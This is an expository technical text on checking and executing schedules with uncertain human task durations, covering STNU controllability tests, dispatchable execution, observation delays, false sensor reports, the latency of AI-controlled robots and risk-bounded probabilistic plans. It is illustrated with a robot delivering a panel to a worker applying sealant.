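Interest in weak controllability has revived because people sometimes decide a duration in advance. Sumic and Vidal describe hospital services and building sites that plan a week ahead, before anyone knows which team will do each task. The plan starts with wide ranges for the durations, which are settled when managers assign the teams a day in advance. Sumic, Li and colleagues, in *Repair of STNUs*, give the example of a factory that must be sure today that it can meet tomorrow's production, although the orders will arrive only tonight. In these cases, an early check shows whether a workable timetable will exist whatever the later decisions are.

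If the check fails, the parties can negotiate. *Introducing Interdependent Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty for Multi-Agent Temporal Planning* (Sumic, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) calls a duration a "contract" if one party controls it and the others can only treat it as contingent. A central planner repairs the joint plan by shrinking the allowed ranges of some contracts until the plan passes. Sumic and Vidal's algorithm helps by reporting the failing cycles, which show which durations to discuss. A later paper by Sumic, Vidal and colleagues, *Centralized and Distributed Approaches for Restoring the Weak Controllability*, also develops a version in which the parties work out the repair among themselves.

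An agreement can narrow the range of a task's duration only as far as the person can control it. A surgical team can promise to start at nine with a full staff, but not that the operation will take exactly two hours. The remaining variation is still contingent, so the plan must be strongly or dynamically controllable over the narrower range.

Narrowing the range of possible work times is sometimes enough to make a fixed timetable work. Suppose the worker's time depends mostly on the size of the frame: 5 to 7 minutes for a small one and 10 to 12 for a large one. If the robot receives the size before she starts, it can leave at minute 5 for a small frame and minute 10 for a large one. With a journey of 2 to 2.9 minutes, the panel always arrives within the original 3-minute window, and the robot doesn't need a sensor to detect when she has finished.

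## Checking whether the robot can succeed by watching and reacting

The sealant plan has no safe fixed timetable. But if a sensor reports when the worker finishes, the robot can react, and the plan may still be dynamically controllable.

*The Dynamic Controllability of Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger, 2013) defines dynamic controllability precisely. A *strategy* is a rule that gives a complete timetable for every outcome. It is *dynamic* if it never relies on the future. If a dynamic strategy sends the robot at minute k in one outcome, it must also send the robot at minute k in any other outcome that looks identical before then. A plan is dynamically controllable if at least one dynamic strategy meets every requirement in every outcome.

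Suppose the robot's drive to the frame takes exactly 2 minutes. If the robot leaves when the worker finishes, the panel arrives 2 minutes later, inside the 3-minute window however long she took. This strategy is dynamic because the robot relies only on the fact that she has finished.

With a 4-minute drive, the robot has to leave between 4 minutes and 1 minute before she finishes. It must leave by minute 4 if she will take 5 minutes, but no earlier than minute 8 if she will take 12. The two jobs look identical at minute 4, so a dynamic strategy that leaves in time for the short job must also leave then for the long one, which is too early.

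Comparing two outcomes is enough to tell whether the robot can succeed in this small plan. A plan with 30 human actions has too many outcomes to compare, so the general test analyzes the graph instead.

### Arrows for a duration the robot does not control

Because the drive time is fixed, the graph needs only three time points: S, when she starts; F, when she finishes; and R, when the robot leaves. With a 2-minute drive, the robot must leave no earlier than 2 minutes before F and no later than 1 minute after it. That gives an arrow from R to F marked 2 and an arrow from F to R marked 1.

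Two labelled arrows, which the literature calls the lower-case and upper-case edges, represent the worker's time. The *lower-case* arrow runs from S to F, marked f:5, and represents the possibility that she takes only 5 minutes. The *upper-case* arrow runs from F to S, marked F:−12, and represents the possibility that she takes the full 12. The labels mark these as possibilities rather than limits the robot can impose.

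Joining arrows produces new limits. The arrow from R to F (2) and the upper-case arrow from F to S (F:−12) join into an arrow from R to S marked F:−10. In the sealant plan, she may finish as late as minute 12, and the robot may leave at most 2 minutes before she finishes. The robot must therefore stay until she finishes or until minute 10, whichever comes first. A conditional limit of this kind is called a *wait*.

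For the 4-minute drive, the arrow from R to F is 4 and the arrow from F to R is −1. The same calculation gives a wait of 8 minutes. The −1 means the robot must leave at least a minute before she finishes. She may finish as early as minute 5, so the robot must leave by minute 4. In the graph, f:5 and −1 combine into an ordinary arrow from S to R marked 4. But the wait prevents the robot from leaving before minute 8 unless she has finished, and she cannot finish before minute 5. The cycle from S to R and back totals 4 − 8 = −4.

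Hunsberger lists five rules for deriving arrows, which come from work by Morris and Muscettola in 2005. Four of them join an arrow from X to Y with an arrow from Y to Z:

| Rule | X to Y | Y to Z | New arrow, X to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case | u | v | u + v |
| Upper case | u | C:v | C:u + v |
| Lower case | y:u | v, if zero or negative | u + v |
| Cross case | y:u | C:v, if zero or negative and C is not Y | C:u + v |

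The fifth, label removal, turns some waits into ordinary limits. The worker needs at least 5 minutes, so a 4-minute wait for her to finish would always run its full length, and we can remove the condition.

The restriction in the lower-case rule separates cases where the robot can react to her finishing from cases where it must prepare in advance. A positive arrow out of F concerns an event that can come after she finishes, so the robot can watch for F first and need not prepare for an early finish. A negative arrow out of F means that something must happen before she finishes, when the robot does not yet know how soon that will be, so it must assume she could finish as early as possible. The cross-case rule applies the same reasoning to waits on a different action. It excludes waits on the same action because she cannot take both her shortest and her longest time on one action.

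A 3-minute drive is exactly on the boundary because it makes the arrow from F to R 0. The rule in the table counts zero as well as negative arrows, so the plan fails. If the robot can react instantly, as Hunsberger and Posenato assume, only negative arrows count and the plan passes, but any delay in noticing that she has finished makes the panel late.

### Which negative cycles matter

With a 2-minute drive, the graph still contains a loop that totals −4, running from S to F (5), to R (1), back to F (2) and back to S (−12). This is the same 4-minute shortfall that ruled out a fixed timetable. The loop combines a requirement in which she takes 5 minutes with another in which she takes 12. A robot that watches her doesn't have to cover both cases with one departure time, as a fixed timetable does.

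The test therefore ignores negative loops that are not *semi-reducible*. A path is semi-reducible if the rules can turn it into one with no lower-case arrows. The loop above is not semi-reducible, because the arrow after f:5 is positive and no rule can remove the f:5. With the 4-minute drive, the corresponding loop has the numbers 5, −1, 4 and −12, which again total −4. But here the lower-case rule can join 5 and −1, so the loop is semi-reducible and the plan fails.

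The central theorem is that a plan is dynamically controllable exactly when its graph has no semi-reducible negative cycle. One half of the proof shows that a plan with such a cycle is not dynamically controllable. Every arrow the rules derive is a limit that any dynamic strategy must satisfy. If these arrows form a negative cycle without lower-case arrows, all the limits in the cycle apply at once when every uncontrolled action takes its longest time. The limits in a negative cycle cannot all be met, so no strategy can cover that outcome.

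The other half shows that a plan without such a cycle always has a workable strategy. The derived arrows give each robot action a window of allowed times. If the robot stays inside the windows and updates them after each event, it never runs out of valid times. Hunsberger credits the theorem to the 2005 paper, a 2006 paper by Morris and his own later work.

### Faster tests

Morris, Muscettola and Vidal published the first test in 2001, and later work has repeatedly cut the running time. In the table, n is the number of time points, m the number of requirements and k the number of contingent durations.

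| Year | Test | Steps grow with |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Morris, Muscettola and Vidal | The plan's size and the size of its numbers |
| 2005 | Morris and Muscettola | n⁵ |
| 2006 | Morris | n⁴ |
| 2014 | Morris | n³ |
| 2018 | RUL−, by Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi | mn + k²n + kn log n |
| 2022 | RUL2021, by Hunsberger and Posenato | mn + k²n + kn log n |

For a plan with 100 time points, 300 requirements and 30 contingent durations, n⁵ is 10 billion, n³ is a million and the last expression is about 140,000. Real running times also depend on constant factors, but the gain is large when each event connects to only a few others.

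*Classical Dynamic Controllability* (2014) proves that the 2001 test needs only n⁴ steps if it is made to stop sooner, because only a core of the derived arrows affects the answer. Researchers had previously classed the test as *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning that its running time could grow with the numbers in the plan, so rewriting minutes as seconds might slow it down. *Revisiting Classical Dynamic* (2015) recommends it as an entry-level test that is easy to implement and has a direct proof of correctness. Those qualities help when someone has to audit the software, and few factory plans are large enough for n⁴ steps to be a problem.

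Hunsberger and Posenato (2022) presented RUL2021 in *Speeding up the RUL¯ Dynamic-Controllability-Checking Algorithm for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*. It has the same worst case as RUL− but is about ten times faster in practice, mainly because it adds far fewer arrows to the graph. For each uncontrolled action, RUL2021 works backward from the action's end, adding up the numbers on the arrows that lead there. It stops following a route once the total reaches the difference between the action's longest and shortest times, which is 7 minutes for the worker. Beyond that point, any wait would be no longer than her shortest time, so the algorithm can replace it with an ordinary arrow.

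In the sealant plan, RUL2021 works backward from F to R and then to F again. This loop totals 3, the width of the window, with either drive time. A loop shorter than 7 is a warning, so RUL2021 next works forward from F to look for a route with a negative total, which would make the plan fail. The only step is +1 with the 2-minute drive, so the plan passes, but −1 with the 4-minute drive, so it fails. The algorithm also rejects a plan if the ordinary and lower-case arrows alone contain a negative cycle, or if it cannot finish processing either of two actions until it has finished the other.

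### Repairing a plan that fails

Most of these tests show only that a plan has failed. Hunsberger and Posenato's findSRNC ("find semi-reducible negative cycle") also returns a cycle responsible for the failure, and its running time grows no faster than RUL2021's.

In one of their examples, the technician who drives to a client must finish the repair within 120 minutes of departure instead of 135. The drive can take up to 40 minutes and the repair up to 90, so findSRNC returns a cycle of length −10. Allowing 130 minutes removes the cycle. So does cutting a total of 10 minutes from the maximum drive and repair times, for example by paying for more reliable transport. The cycle also includes the constraint that the repair cannot start before the technician arrives, which no designer can relax.

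For the 4-minute sealant plan, the cycle has the numbers 5, −1, 4 and −12. A designer might conclude that the plan needs 4 more minutes from somewhere. But raising the −1 to 0 is enough, if the robot can react instantly, because the lower-case arrow then has no negative arrow to join and the cycle stops being semi-reducible. The size of the repair therefore depends on which number the designer changes:

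| Change | Amount needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let the panel come later after she finishes | 1 minute | The window grows from 3 to 4 minutes |
| Move the robot's waiting place closer | 1 minute | The drive falls from 4 to 3 minutes |
| Narrow the range of her times | 4 minutes | She must take 5 to 8 minutes, or 9 to 12 |
| Let the panel come before she finishes | 4 minutes | The robot may enter while she is working |

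The last change would let the plan pass the test but remove her protection, and narrowing the range needs evidence. Unless a slower-setting sealant is available, the easiest change is usually to move the place where the robot waits. The robot can drive the first 2 minutes while she is still working, stop at a holding point outside her workspace, and leave from there when she finishes. The remaining drive then takes 2 minutes, which leaves the robot a minute to detect that she is done. The designer has to run the test again after each change because a plan may contain more than one negative cycle.

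The cycles can in theory be very long, because one arrow may appear in a cycle many times. Hunsberger calls the longest ones "magic loops". With k contingent durations, they have 3 × 2ᵏ − 2 arrows, which is 22 for three durations and more than 3 million for twenty. findSRNC stores each repeated stretch only once, so its memory use stays manageable.

Such cycles seem to be rare. Hunsberger and Posenato ran findSRNC on 500 randomly generated plans that fail the test, each with 500 to 2,500 time points arranged as five parallel lines of work. The average cycle had fewer than nine arrows in compact form and about 14 to 15 in full, and none repeated an arrow. A designer can read a cycle that short to see which actions and deadlines conflict. However, random plans are only a rough guide to factory plans.

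### Running a plan that passes

A successful test shows that a strategy exists, but does not produce one. Writing out the robot's reaction to every possible course of events would take an exponential amount of space. Instead, as events happen, a program called the *executive* calculates when each robot action should start.

The simplest executive keeps a window of allowed times for each event. When an event happens, it updates only the windows of events that share an arrow with that event. This is fast, but it can fail on a plan that has passed the test. In the original version of the technician's plan, the arrows present after running RUL2021 seem to allow a departure at any time from 9:00 to 9:50. But if the technician leaves at 9:00 and drives for 20 minutes, the repair must start by 9:30, and the client allows no work before 10:00. The safe window is 9:30 to 9:50. No single arrow represents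 the 9:30 lower limit, so an executive that checks only neighbouring events misses it.

A network is *dispatchable* if an executive can run it safely with only these quick local updates. Conversion adds the missing arrows before work starts. It usually must add waits too, because ordinary arrows cannot express them. If the robot in the sealant plan could never leave before minute 10, a worker who finished at minute 5 would get her panel at minute 12, 4 minutes too late.

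Morris showed in 2014 how to convert any dynamically controllable plan into dispatchable form, and argued informally that an executive could then run it safely. Hunsberger and Posenato, in *Foundations of Dispatchability for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, specified such an executive, RTE*, and supplied the proof. RTE* repeats four steps:

1. Find the robot actions that are *enabled*, meaning that every event that must come before them has happened.
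2. Choose one of these actions and a time t within its window, and plan to start it at t if nothing else happens first. If no action is enabled, wait for an event that nature controls.
3. Watch until t arrives or an uncontrolled event occurs.
4. Record what happened, update the neighbouring windows and cancel any waits that the event has ended.

In the sealant plan with a 2-minute drive, the worker starts at minute 0 and RTE* records the 10-minute wait. It may then plan to send the robot at minute 10 if she is still working. If she finishes at minute 8, RTE* cancels the wait and shortens the robot's window so that the robot must leave by minute 9. If she is still working at minute 10, the robot leaves, and the panel arrives at minute 12.

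In their proof, Hunsberger and Posenato compare RTE* with the older executive for ordinary networks. In any one outcome, the plan is an ordinary network, and they show that each run of RTE* matches, event for event, a run of the older executive on one of these networks. At each step, the two executives have produced the same times, and those times would be allowed in every outcome consistent with what has happened so far. Waits can only make RTE* stricter, so any time it chooses is one the older executive could have chosen.

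The waits cannot leave RTE* without a valid time either. If every action now in progress takes its longest time, the waits apply in full, and RTE* has the same windows as the older executive. The older executive always has a valid time because all the ordinary networks are dispatchable, so RTE* has one too. A plan is therefore dispatchable exactly when every run of RTE*, with uncontrolled durations within their limits, meets every requirement.

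### Networks with the fewest arrows

Each arrow in a dispatchable network adds work for the executive during the job. Hunsberger and Posenato's *A faster algorithm for converting simple temporal networks with uncertainty* (2023) sped up the conversion but did not try to minimise the number of arrows. Their *Converting Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty into Minimal Equivalent Dispatchable Form* (2024) introduced the first method that did, and its number of steps grows with kn³. Later that year, their *Faster Algorithm for Converting an STNU into Minimal Dispatchable Form* reduced this to n³, but the algorithm contained an error.

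The error concerned waits that compete with each other. A minimising algorithm has to find the strictest limit that the plan implies between each pair of events, and a route between two events may end in a wait on some uncontrolled action. A wait lapses when the action ends, so it contributes either its full length or the action's actual duration, whichever is shorter. Hunsberger and Posenato (2025), in *A Better Algorithm for Converting an STNU into Minimal Dispatchable Form*, give an example with three routes between the same two events. The route with the most negative total sets the strictest limit:

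| Route | Action takes 2 | Action takes 4 | Action takes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, then a wait of 8 | −5 | −7 | −11 |
| −5, then a wait of 5 | −7 | −9 | −10 |
| −6, then a wait of 2 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Each route is the strictest for one of the durations. The faulty algorithm treated one route as sufficient for every purpose, so it could miss some implied limits. It used those limits to decide which arrows the executive didn't need, so the error probably makes the network larger than necessary rather than unsafe.

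Hunsberger and Posenato found the mistake while developing a fuller theory of the structures involved, in which several such choices of route are nested. Tests might not have revealed it, because they found none of these nested structures in their standard set of random plans. A proof of safety that relies on planning software also depends on that software being correct, and a good record on test plans is limited evidence that it is.

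They have since published two corrected methods. The number of steps the first needs grows with n³ + k²n log n. When both started from the same compact networks, it took more than twice as long on the standard plans as the 2024 method that needs kn³ steps, because it searched for nested structures those plans lacked. On plans with four levels of nesting it was much faster, and the older method exceeded a 30-minute limit at 2,000 time points. The number of steps the second method needs grows with mn + kn² + n² log n, and it was about ten times faster than the older method in the tests published with it. Hunsberger and Posenato caution that its advantage may depend on how much nesting real plans contain, which nobody has yet measured.

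The benefit during the work is clearer. The smallest networks had about a hundredth as many arrows as those from Morris's conversion, and RTE* handled each event about a hundred times faster. Producing these networks took several minutes for plans of 1,500 time points, which are far larger than the plan for a cell with one worker and one robot. That delay is acceptable before a shift begins.

### When a job runs past its limit

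Two strategies that are valid under the proof can behave very differently when a person exceeds the limit. With the 2-minute drive, one strategy is for the robot to leave at minute 10 if the worker has not finished, and the other is to always wait until it sees her finish. The table gives the panel's arrival time for each.

| Her time | Leave by minute 10 | Wait to see her finish |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | Minute 10 | Minute 10 |
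| 11 minutes | Minute 12 | Minute 13 |
| 12 minutes | Minute 12 | Minute 14 |
| 13 minutes | Minute 12, while she is still working | Minute 15 |

Leaving at minute 10 is safe only if she finishes by minute 12, as she is supposed to. If she takes longer, the panel will arrive while she is still working, just as it would on a fixed timetable. Waiting to see her finish does not rely on that limit, but on jobs longer than 10 minutes the panel arrives up to 2 minutes later, though still within the 3-minute window.

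An executive treats these strategies alike unless the plan distinguishes them. RTE* allows both, and an executive set to act as early as possible will choose to leave at minute 10. Hunsberger and Posenato used this setting in their speed tests. The arrow from R to F marked 2 does not prevent this choice, because only a negative arrow makes the executive hold one event back until another has happened. Converting the plan to the fewest arrows removes this arrow, since the 10-minute wait already implies it for any job of up to 12 minutes. In the technician's plan, the same conversion removes the arrow that prevents the repair from starting before the technician arrives.

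A designer who wants the robot to wait can require it in the plan to leave at least one second after the human finishes. The arrow from R to F then becomes negative, and the robot's departure is not enabled until the sensor reports F, whether she takes 12 minutes or 20. The plan still passes the test because the robot has the rest of a minute to leave. The conversion keeps this arrow because no other arrow in the sealant plan enforces the one-second gap.

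## Planning for late or missing news of what the person has done

A robot that leaves when the worker finishes must first learn that she has finished. The test for dynamic controllability assumes that it learns this immediately, but in practice there can be an *observation delay*, which is the time between an event and the robot's learning of it. A camera system may need several seconds of video to tell that the worker has put the sealant gun down for good, and a radio link may have to resend a dropped message. In space, distance alone adds a delay, which NASA expects to be about 3 to 10 seconds each way on the Moon and 4 to 24 minutes on a Mars mission.

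With the 2-minute drive and the 3-minute window, the sealant plan tolerates a delay of up to 1 minute, and no strategy works if the delay is longer. Suppose the news takes 90 seconds to arrive. If she takes 5 minutes, the robot must leave by minute 6, but the news arrives at minute 6.5. If she takes 12 minutes, the robot must not leave before minute 10. At minute 6 the robot has no news in either case, so it cannot tell whether to leave or wait.

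The graph gives the same answer after one change to the lower-case rule. When news is instant, the rule joins f:5 only to arrows marked zero or less. With a 90-second delay, the robot cannot react to F in time for anything due within 90 seconds of it, so the rule must also cover the arrow from F to R, which is marked 1. Joining f:5 to that arrow gives a new arrow from S to R marked 6, so the robot must leave by minute 6. The 10-minute wait still applies, and the cycle totals 6 − 10 = −4.

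### Delay controllability

Bhargava, Muise and colleagues (2018) generalized this idea in *Delay Controllability*. A *delay function* specifies how long after each contingent time point the robot learns of it, from zero to infinity. A plan is *delay controllable* for a given delay function if the robot can meet every requirement by reacting only to news that has already arrived. This property is the same as dynamic controllability when every delay is zero, and the same as strong controllability when every delay is infinite, because the robot then never learns of any contingent time point. One test works for any delay function, and its number of steps grows with n³ for n time points.

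The cases in between help a designer decide what to measure. Suppose two workers seal opposite sides of a frame and a camera covers only one of them. The designer can enter a delay of a few seconds for the worker on camera and an infinite delay for the other, and the test shows whether the plan needs a second camera. *Multi-agent coordination under limited communication* (2020) automates a similar choice for teams that can decide when to communicate. Its algorithm picks a low-cost set of times to send messages, and it also covers how to adjust them when the network is unreliable.

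### When the delay itself varies

If the delay is fixed, the robot can work out exactly when an event happened by subtracting the delay from the time the news arrived. Real delays vary, so the robot may learn only a range of possible times. *Variable-Delay Controllability*, by Bhargava, Muise and Williams, gives the example of someone who finished lunch at 1:08 and can say hours later only that it was between 1:00 and 1:15. In the paper's model, the designer gives each delay a minimum and a maximum, and the plan must work for every combination of durations and delays within the limits.

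In the sealant plan, only the longest delay matters, because the robot can leave as soon as it gets the news. Variation in the delay also matters when the robot must avoid acting too soon. Suppose a different sealant has to cure a little, so the panel must arrive 5 to 8 minutes after she finishes, and the robot must leave 3 to 6 minutes after she finishes. If the news always takes exactly 4 minutes, the robot can leave when it receives it. But if the news takes anywhere from 0 to 4 minutes and arrives at minute 9, she may have finished at minute 5, which requires the robot to leave by minute 11, or at minute 9, which requires it to wait until at least minute 12. No departure time satisfies both requirements, so the plan fails even though the longest delay is still 4 minutes.

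Bhargava and colleagues check such plans by converting them into plans with fixed delays. Take an action that lasts between a and b minutes, with news of its end arriving between p and q minutes later:

1. If p and q are equal, or q is infinite, use q as the fixed delay.
2. If q − p is at least as large as b − a, treat the end as something the robot never learns of. When news of the sealing takes 0 to 7 minutes, a message at minute 12 fits every finishing time from 5 to 12, so it adds nothing.
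3. Otherwise, replace the end of the action by the arrival of the news, which the robot sees at once. Let the news arrive between a + q and b + p minutes after the start. If another event had to come u to v minutes after the end, it must now come u − p to v − q minutes after the news.

For the curing sealant, the third step puts the arrival of the news between minutes 9 and 12. The robot must wait at least 3 minutes but no more than 2 minutes after the news arrives, which is impossible.

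The range in the third step can be narrower than the full range of possible arrival times, minutes 5 to 16, because an early or late message narrows down when she finished. A message at minute 6 means that she finished between minutes 5 and 6, whereas one at minute 10 leaves every time from 6 to 10 open. The hardest cases are messages that arrive between minutes 9 and 12, and a plan that can handle those can handle the rest.

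The conversion looks at each requirement at most twice, so the n³ steps of the fixed-delay test dominate the total.

During the work, the executive follows the converted plan with two adjustments. If news arrives before a + q, the executive waits until a + q to act on it. If no news has arrived by b + p, the executive proceeds as if it had. In the original sealant plan with a delay of 0 to 1 minute, the executive would treat the worker as finished at minute 12 even without a report. Like leaving at minute 10, this is safe only if she keeps to her limit. The designer can again make the robot wait for the report, since the panel would still arrive within 3 minutes of her finish.

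Bhargava and colleagues also measured how often a simpler model gives the wrong answer. They generated 1,000 random plans with ten contingent durations each. News of each event could be delayed by anything from zero to a randomly chosen maximum. The exact test passed 267 plans and failed 733. They then treated each delay as fixed at its minimum, midpoint or maximum.

| Delay assumed | Plans wrongly passed, of 733 |
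|---|---|
| Minimum | 289 |
| Midpoint | 33 |
| Maximum | 21 |

All three versions erred only by passing plans they should have failed, which is the dangerous kind of error. The version that assumes the minimum delay passed 39% of the plans it should have failed. Because the minimum was always zero, this version is the same as the ordinary test for dynamic controllability. Assuming the maximum delay is much better but still not safe, as the curing sealant example shows. The error rate for that version rose from 3.0% to 5.2% when Bhargava and colleagues made long delays more common. These rates are for random plans and could be higher or lower in a real factory.

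### A scheduler for uncertain delay

In *Distributed Multi-Agent Decision Making Under Uncertain Communication*, Pittman (2023) built a scheduler that decides when an agent should act if news of other events reaches it after an unknown delay. Pittman connected the scheduler to an existing executive and added a strategy for coordinating several agents, each running its own scheduler. The scheduler performed as expected, and in the laboratory, agents with uncertain communication carried out a scenario inspired by human spaceflight.

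The demonstrations, unlike the tests on random plans, are evidence that the theory can be used in a working executive. They do not establish that radio links on a mission would stay within the plan's delay limits. If a message takes longer than its stated maximum, the proof no longer applies, just as when a person exceeds a time limit.

### Teammates who do not communicate

Sometimes no message will come, and the team has only a shared plan. Casanova and colleagues divide an STNU among several agents. Each agent controls some time points and sees some uncontrolled ones as soon as they occur, but cannot directly observe the rest. If two outcomes look the same to an agent, the team's strategy must also have that agent act at the same times in both.

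In their example, agent A starts a process whose result agent B sees 1 to 4 minutes later. B must do its own step 4 to 6 minutes after seeing the result, and A must do a second step 6 to 8 minutes after B's. If A could see B's step, it would wait 6 minutes and then act. Since A may not see it, A acts at minutes 4 and 19 whatever happens. B sees the result between minutes 5 and 8, and because only B can see when it arrives, B adjusts its wait to absorb the variation. It waits 6 minutes if the result comes by minute 7 and 4 minutes if it comes later, so its step always falls between minutes 11 and 13. A's second step is then 6 to 8 minutes later, as required.

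A planner must work out such an arrangement centrally before the agents separate. There can be many ways to divide a shared requirement into private ones, so Casanova and colleagues search for a suitable division using mixed-integer linear programming, a general optimisation method that can be slow on large problems.

A colleague who knows the plan and can see the robot will normally adapt to it, which an STNU also fails to model. *Simple Temporal Networks for Improvisational Teamwork* (Morgan, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) models this case with a network called an STN-IT, in which whole teammates are uncontrollable instead of single durations. The robot fixes its own times in advance, and the schedule must work for every choice the teammate might make after seeing what the robot has done so far.

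Their example is a robot and a person packing a box. Each presses a button to start. The robot must put the box on the table 4 to 5 seconds after its own press and 2 to 8 seconds after the person's. The person adds packing material 1 to 3 seconds later, and the robot places the item 0 to 5 seconds after that. The person must seal the box 2 to 8 seconds after the item goes in and 4 to 6 seconds after adding the packing. Everything must be done within 11 seconds. The exact method returns this schedule:

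| Step | Who | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Press the robot's button | Robot | 0 |
| Press the person's button | Person | 0 to 3 |
| Put the box on the table | Robot | 5 |
| Add packing material | Person | 6 to 7 |
| Place the item | Robot | 9 |
| Seal the box | Person | 11 |

The robot's actions narrow the person's choices. Once the robot presses its button at second 0, the box must be on the table by second 5. That happens at least 2 seconds after the person presses, so the person has to press by second 3.

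The schedule in the last row is demanding for the person, who has to seal the box at exactly second 11. If the robot placed the item at second 7 instead, someone who had added the packing at second 6 could seal the box at any time from second 10 to second 11. The method returns any valid schedule unless the designer specifies a preference. For work with people, the designer should specify a preference for schedules that give them more leeway in their timing.

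On 1,000 generated problems with 10 to 100 time points, the exact method found a valid schedule for 634, found that 355 had none, and ran out of time on 11. A faster approximation returned an answer every time, but only 286 of its schedules were valid. Doing each robot action as early as possible gave 333 valid schedules.

These results assume that the teammate knows the whole plan, sees every event as it happens and never breaks a rule that can still be kept. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may suit another robot better than a person, and they tested the schedules only against simulated teammates. Treating the person's timing as contingent is more cautious for a safety requirement, though more plans will then fail the check.

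### The robot's own thinking time

A robot may need time to decide what to do after the news arrives. In the sealant plan, the 1 minute of slack has to cover all the time between her finish and the robot's departure. If the camera software takes 10 seconds to recognise the finish, the message takes 5 and the robot's software takes 50 to decide what to do, the panel arrives 5 seconds late. The designer can account for this in the check by adding the computing time to the observation delay.

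This matters most for robots controlled by large learned models, which may take many seconds to make each decision. Most tests of such robots pause the simulated world while the model computes. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 60 simulated tasks with time limits, such as pressing an emergency stop soon after a fault warning. They ran the tasks both with the clock stopped during computation and with it running, and counted a task as a success only if the robot completed it on time.

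| Model | Clock stops | Clock runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| π0.5, trained on most of the tasks | 10.3% | 8.3% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are general-purpose models that controlled the robot through software tools. π0.5 is a much faster model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so its performance dropped little when the clock ran. Gemini's performance dropped less than GPT-6 Astra's partly because it needed fewer decisions, a median of 3 per successful attempt compared with GPT-6 Astra's 6. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues varied only how fast GPT-6 Astra produced text. Its success rate rose from 5.7% at 35 tokens (word fragments) a second to 18.0% at 3,000.

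Even with no time limits, GPT-6 Astra completed just 22.8% of the tasks, so delay is not the only problem. The tasks were feasible, since people controlling the robot remotely succeeded on time in 96% of attempts.

*Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap on 18 simulated tasks, such as turning off the heat before milk boils over. When computation ran at its real speed, every automated method scored zero, while people controlling the robot arms scored 85.4%. When the researchers counted computation as 100 times faster, the best method reached 50.8%. They also set the delay per decision directly. Scores ranged from 35.7% to 62.7% when the delay was under 6% of the time available, and from 1.9% to 21.5% when it was 20% or more.

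Robots often need several decisions in a row, so even decisions that each take a fifth of the window can use up the available time. In one milk run, each decision took 5 seconds and the robot had 7.1 seconds left. It succeeded because the model ordered the heat off at once. If it had checked the milk again first, it would have needed a second decision and run out of time. A designer should therefore count every decision that the robot may need before it leaves. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the average decision took between 12 and 131 seconds, depending on the control software. The sealant plan allows one minute, which is enough for about five decisions at the fastest average but not for even one at the slowest.

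Gaps between observations can also make the robot learn of events late or miss them. In a test based on the game Whack-a-Mole, four of six moles appeared and disappeared between one observation and the next. If the sealant robot checks on the worker every 40 seconds, waiting for the next check can use up 40 seconds of the slack.

For plans like the sealant one, it seems best to keep the large model out of the steps between her finishing and the robot leaving. The model can choose a route while she is still working. When news arrives that she has finished, the executive only has to compare a few time values and can then send the robot.

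Learned models can also act too early. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on laboratory tasks, then delayed the events it had to react to beyond their timing in training. Its success rate fell from 50.0% to 10.5%, and it responded too early in 66% of the attempts. In another task, the robot had learned to lift a film out of a bath after 12 seconds. When the instruction changed to 15 seconds, it still lifted the film after about 12 and failed in all ten attempts. The model had in effect learned a fixed timetable from its examples. A sealant robot trained mostly on 8-minute jobs might set off at minute 8 whether or not she had finished, so an executive that enforces the wait should control when the robot leaves.

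### False reports

In all these models, news may be late, vague or missing, but it is never false. Suppose the worker steps back at minute 6 to change a nozzle and the camera system wrongly reports that she has finished. The executive cancels the wait and sends the robot, which arrives with the panel at minute 8. If she needs until minute 11, the robot is in her workspace for the last 3 minutes of the job, even though the executive followed the plan correctly. Modelling a longer observation delay does not represent this error, because the report came before the event.

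A missing report is less dangerous if the robot stays where it is until one arrives. The sealant may be wasted, but the robot does not enter the person's workspace.

The executive can reject some false reports by comparing them with the time limits. A report at minute 3 is suspect because the worker needs at least 5 minutes, but one at minute 6 is plausible. If the camera system is wrong in this way on 1 job in 200, a worker who seals 40 frames a week will encounter the error about once every five weeks.

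The usual remedy is to ask for confirmation, for example by having her press a button as well. If the button is also wrong on 1 job in 200 and the two errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 job in 40,000. Two cameras would be a poorer choice, because the same step back could cause the same error in both. Confirmation also takes time. If the system waits 20 seconds to check that she has not returned to the frame, only 40 seconds of slack remain.

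## Limiting the probability of failure when human times have no firm limit

The checks so far treat 5 and 12 minutes as firm limits on the worker's time, but a job could always take longer, and a plan with a deadline cannot allow for every possible duration. A planner can instead describe the worker's times with a probability distribution and cap the chance of failure.

A *probabilistic simple temporal network*, or pSTN, is a plan in which uncertain durations have probability distributions instead of fixed limits. The *risk* of a strategy is the probability that the durations break at least one requirement. A *chance constraint* is an upper limit on that probability, written Δ. *Chance-Constrained Probabilistic Simple Temporal Problems* (Fang, Yu and Williams, 2014) describes a planner that looks for the best schedule whose risk is at most Δ. An earlier method only minimised risk. In a car-sharing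 scheme, that method could reserve cars indefinitely, because a longer reservation always makes a late return less likely.

Suppose the worker's times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 8.5 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. About 98% of her jobs then take between 5 and 12 minutes, with about 1% taking longer and about 1% taking less time.

### Dividing the permitted risk

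The exact risk is hard to calculate when several durations interact, because the calculation has to cover every combination of lengths. *Risk allocation* avoids that calculation by dividing a permitted total probability of failure among the uncertain durations.

1. Give each uncertain duration two shares of the permitted risk, one for being unexpectedly short and one for being unexpectedly long.
2. Cut off each end, or *tail*, of the distribution at the point where the probability beyond it equals its share. This leaves an interval with firm limits.
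3. Add up the probability left outside all the intervals, and make sure that the sum is at most Δ.
4. Treat the intervals as contingent durations in an STNU and check that it is controllable.

If the STNU passes, the strategy's risk is at most Δ. When every duration falls inside its interval, the STNU proof applies and all the requirements hold, so a failure requires at least one duration outside its interval. By *Boole's inequality*, also called the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are related.

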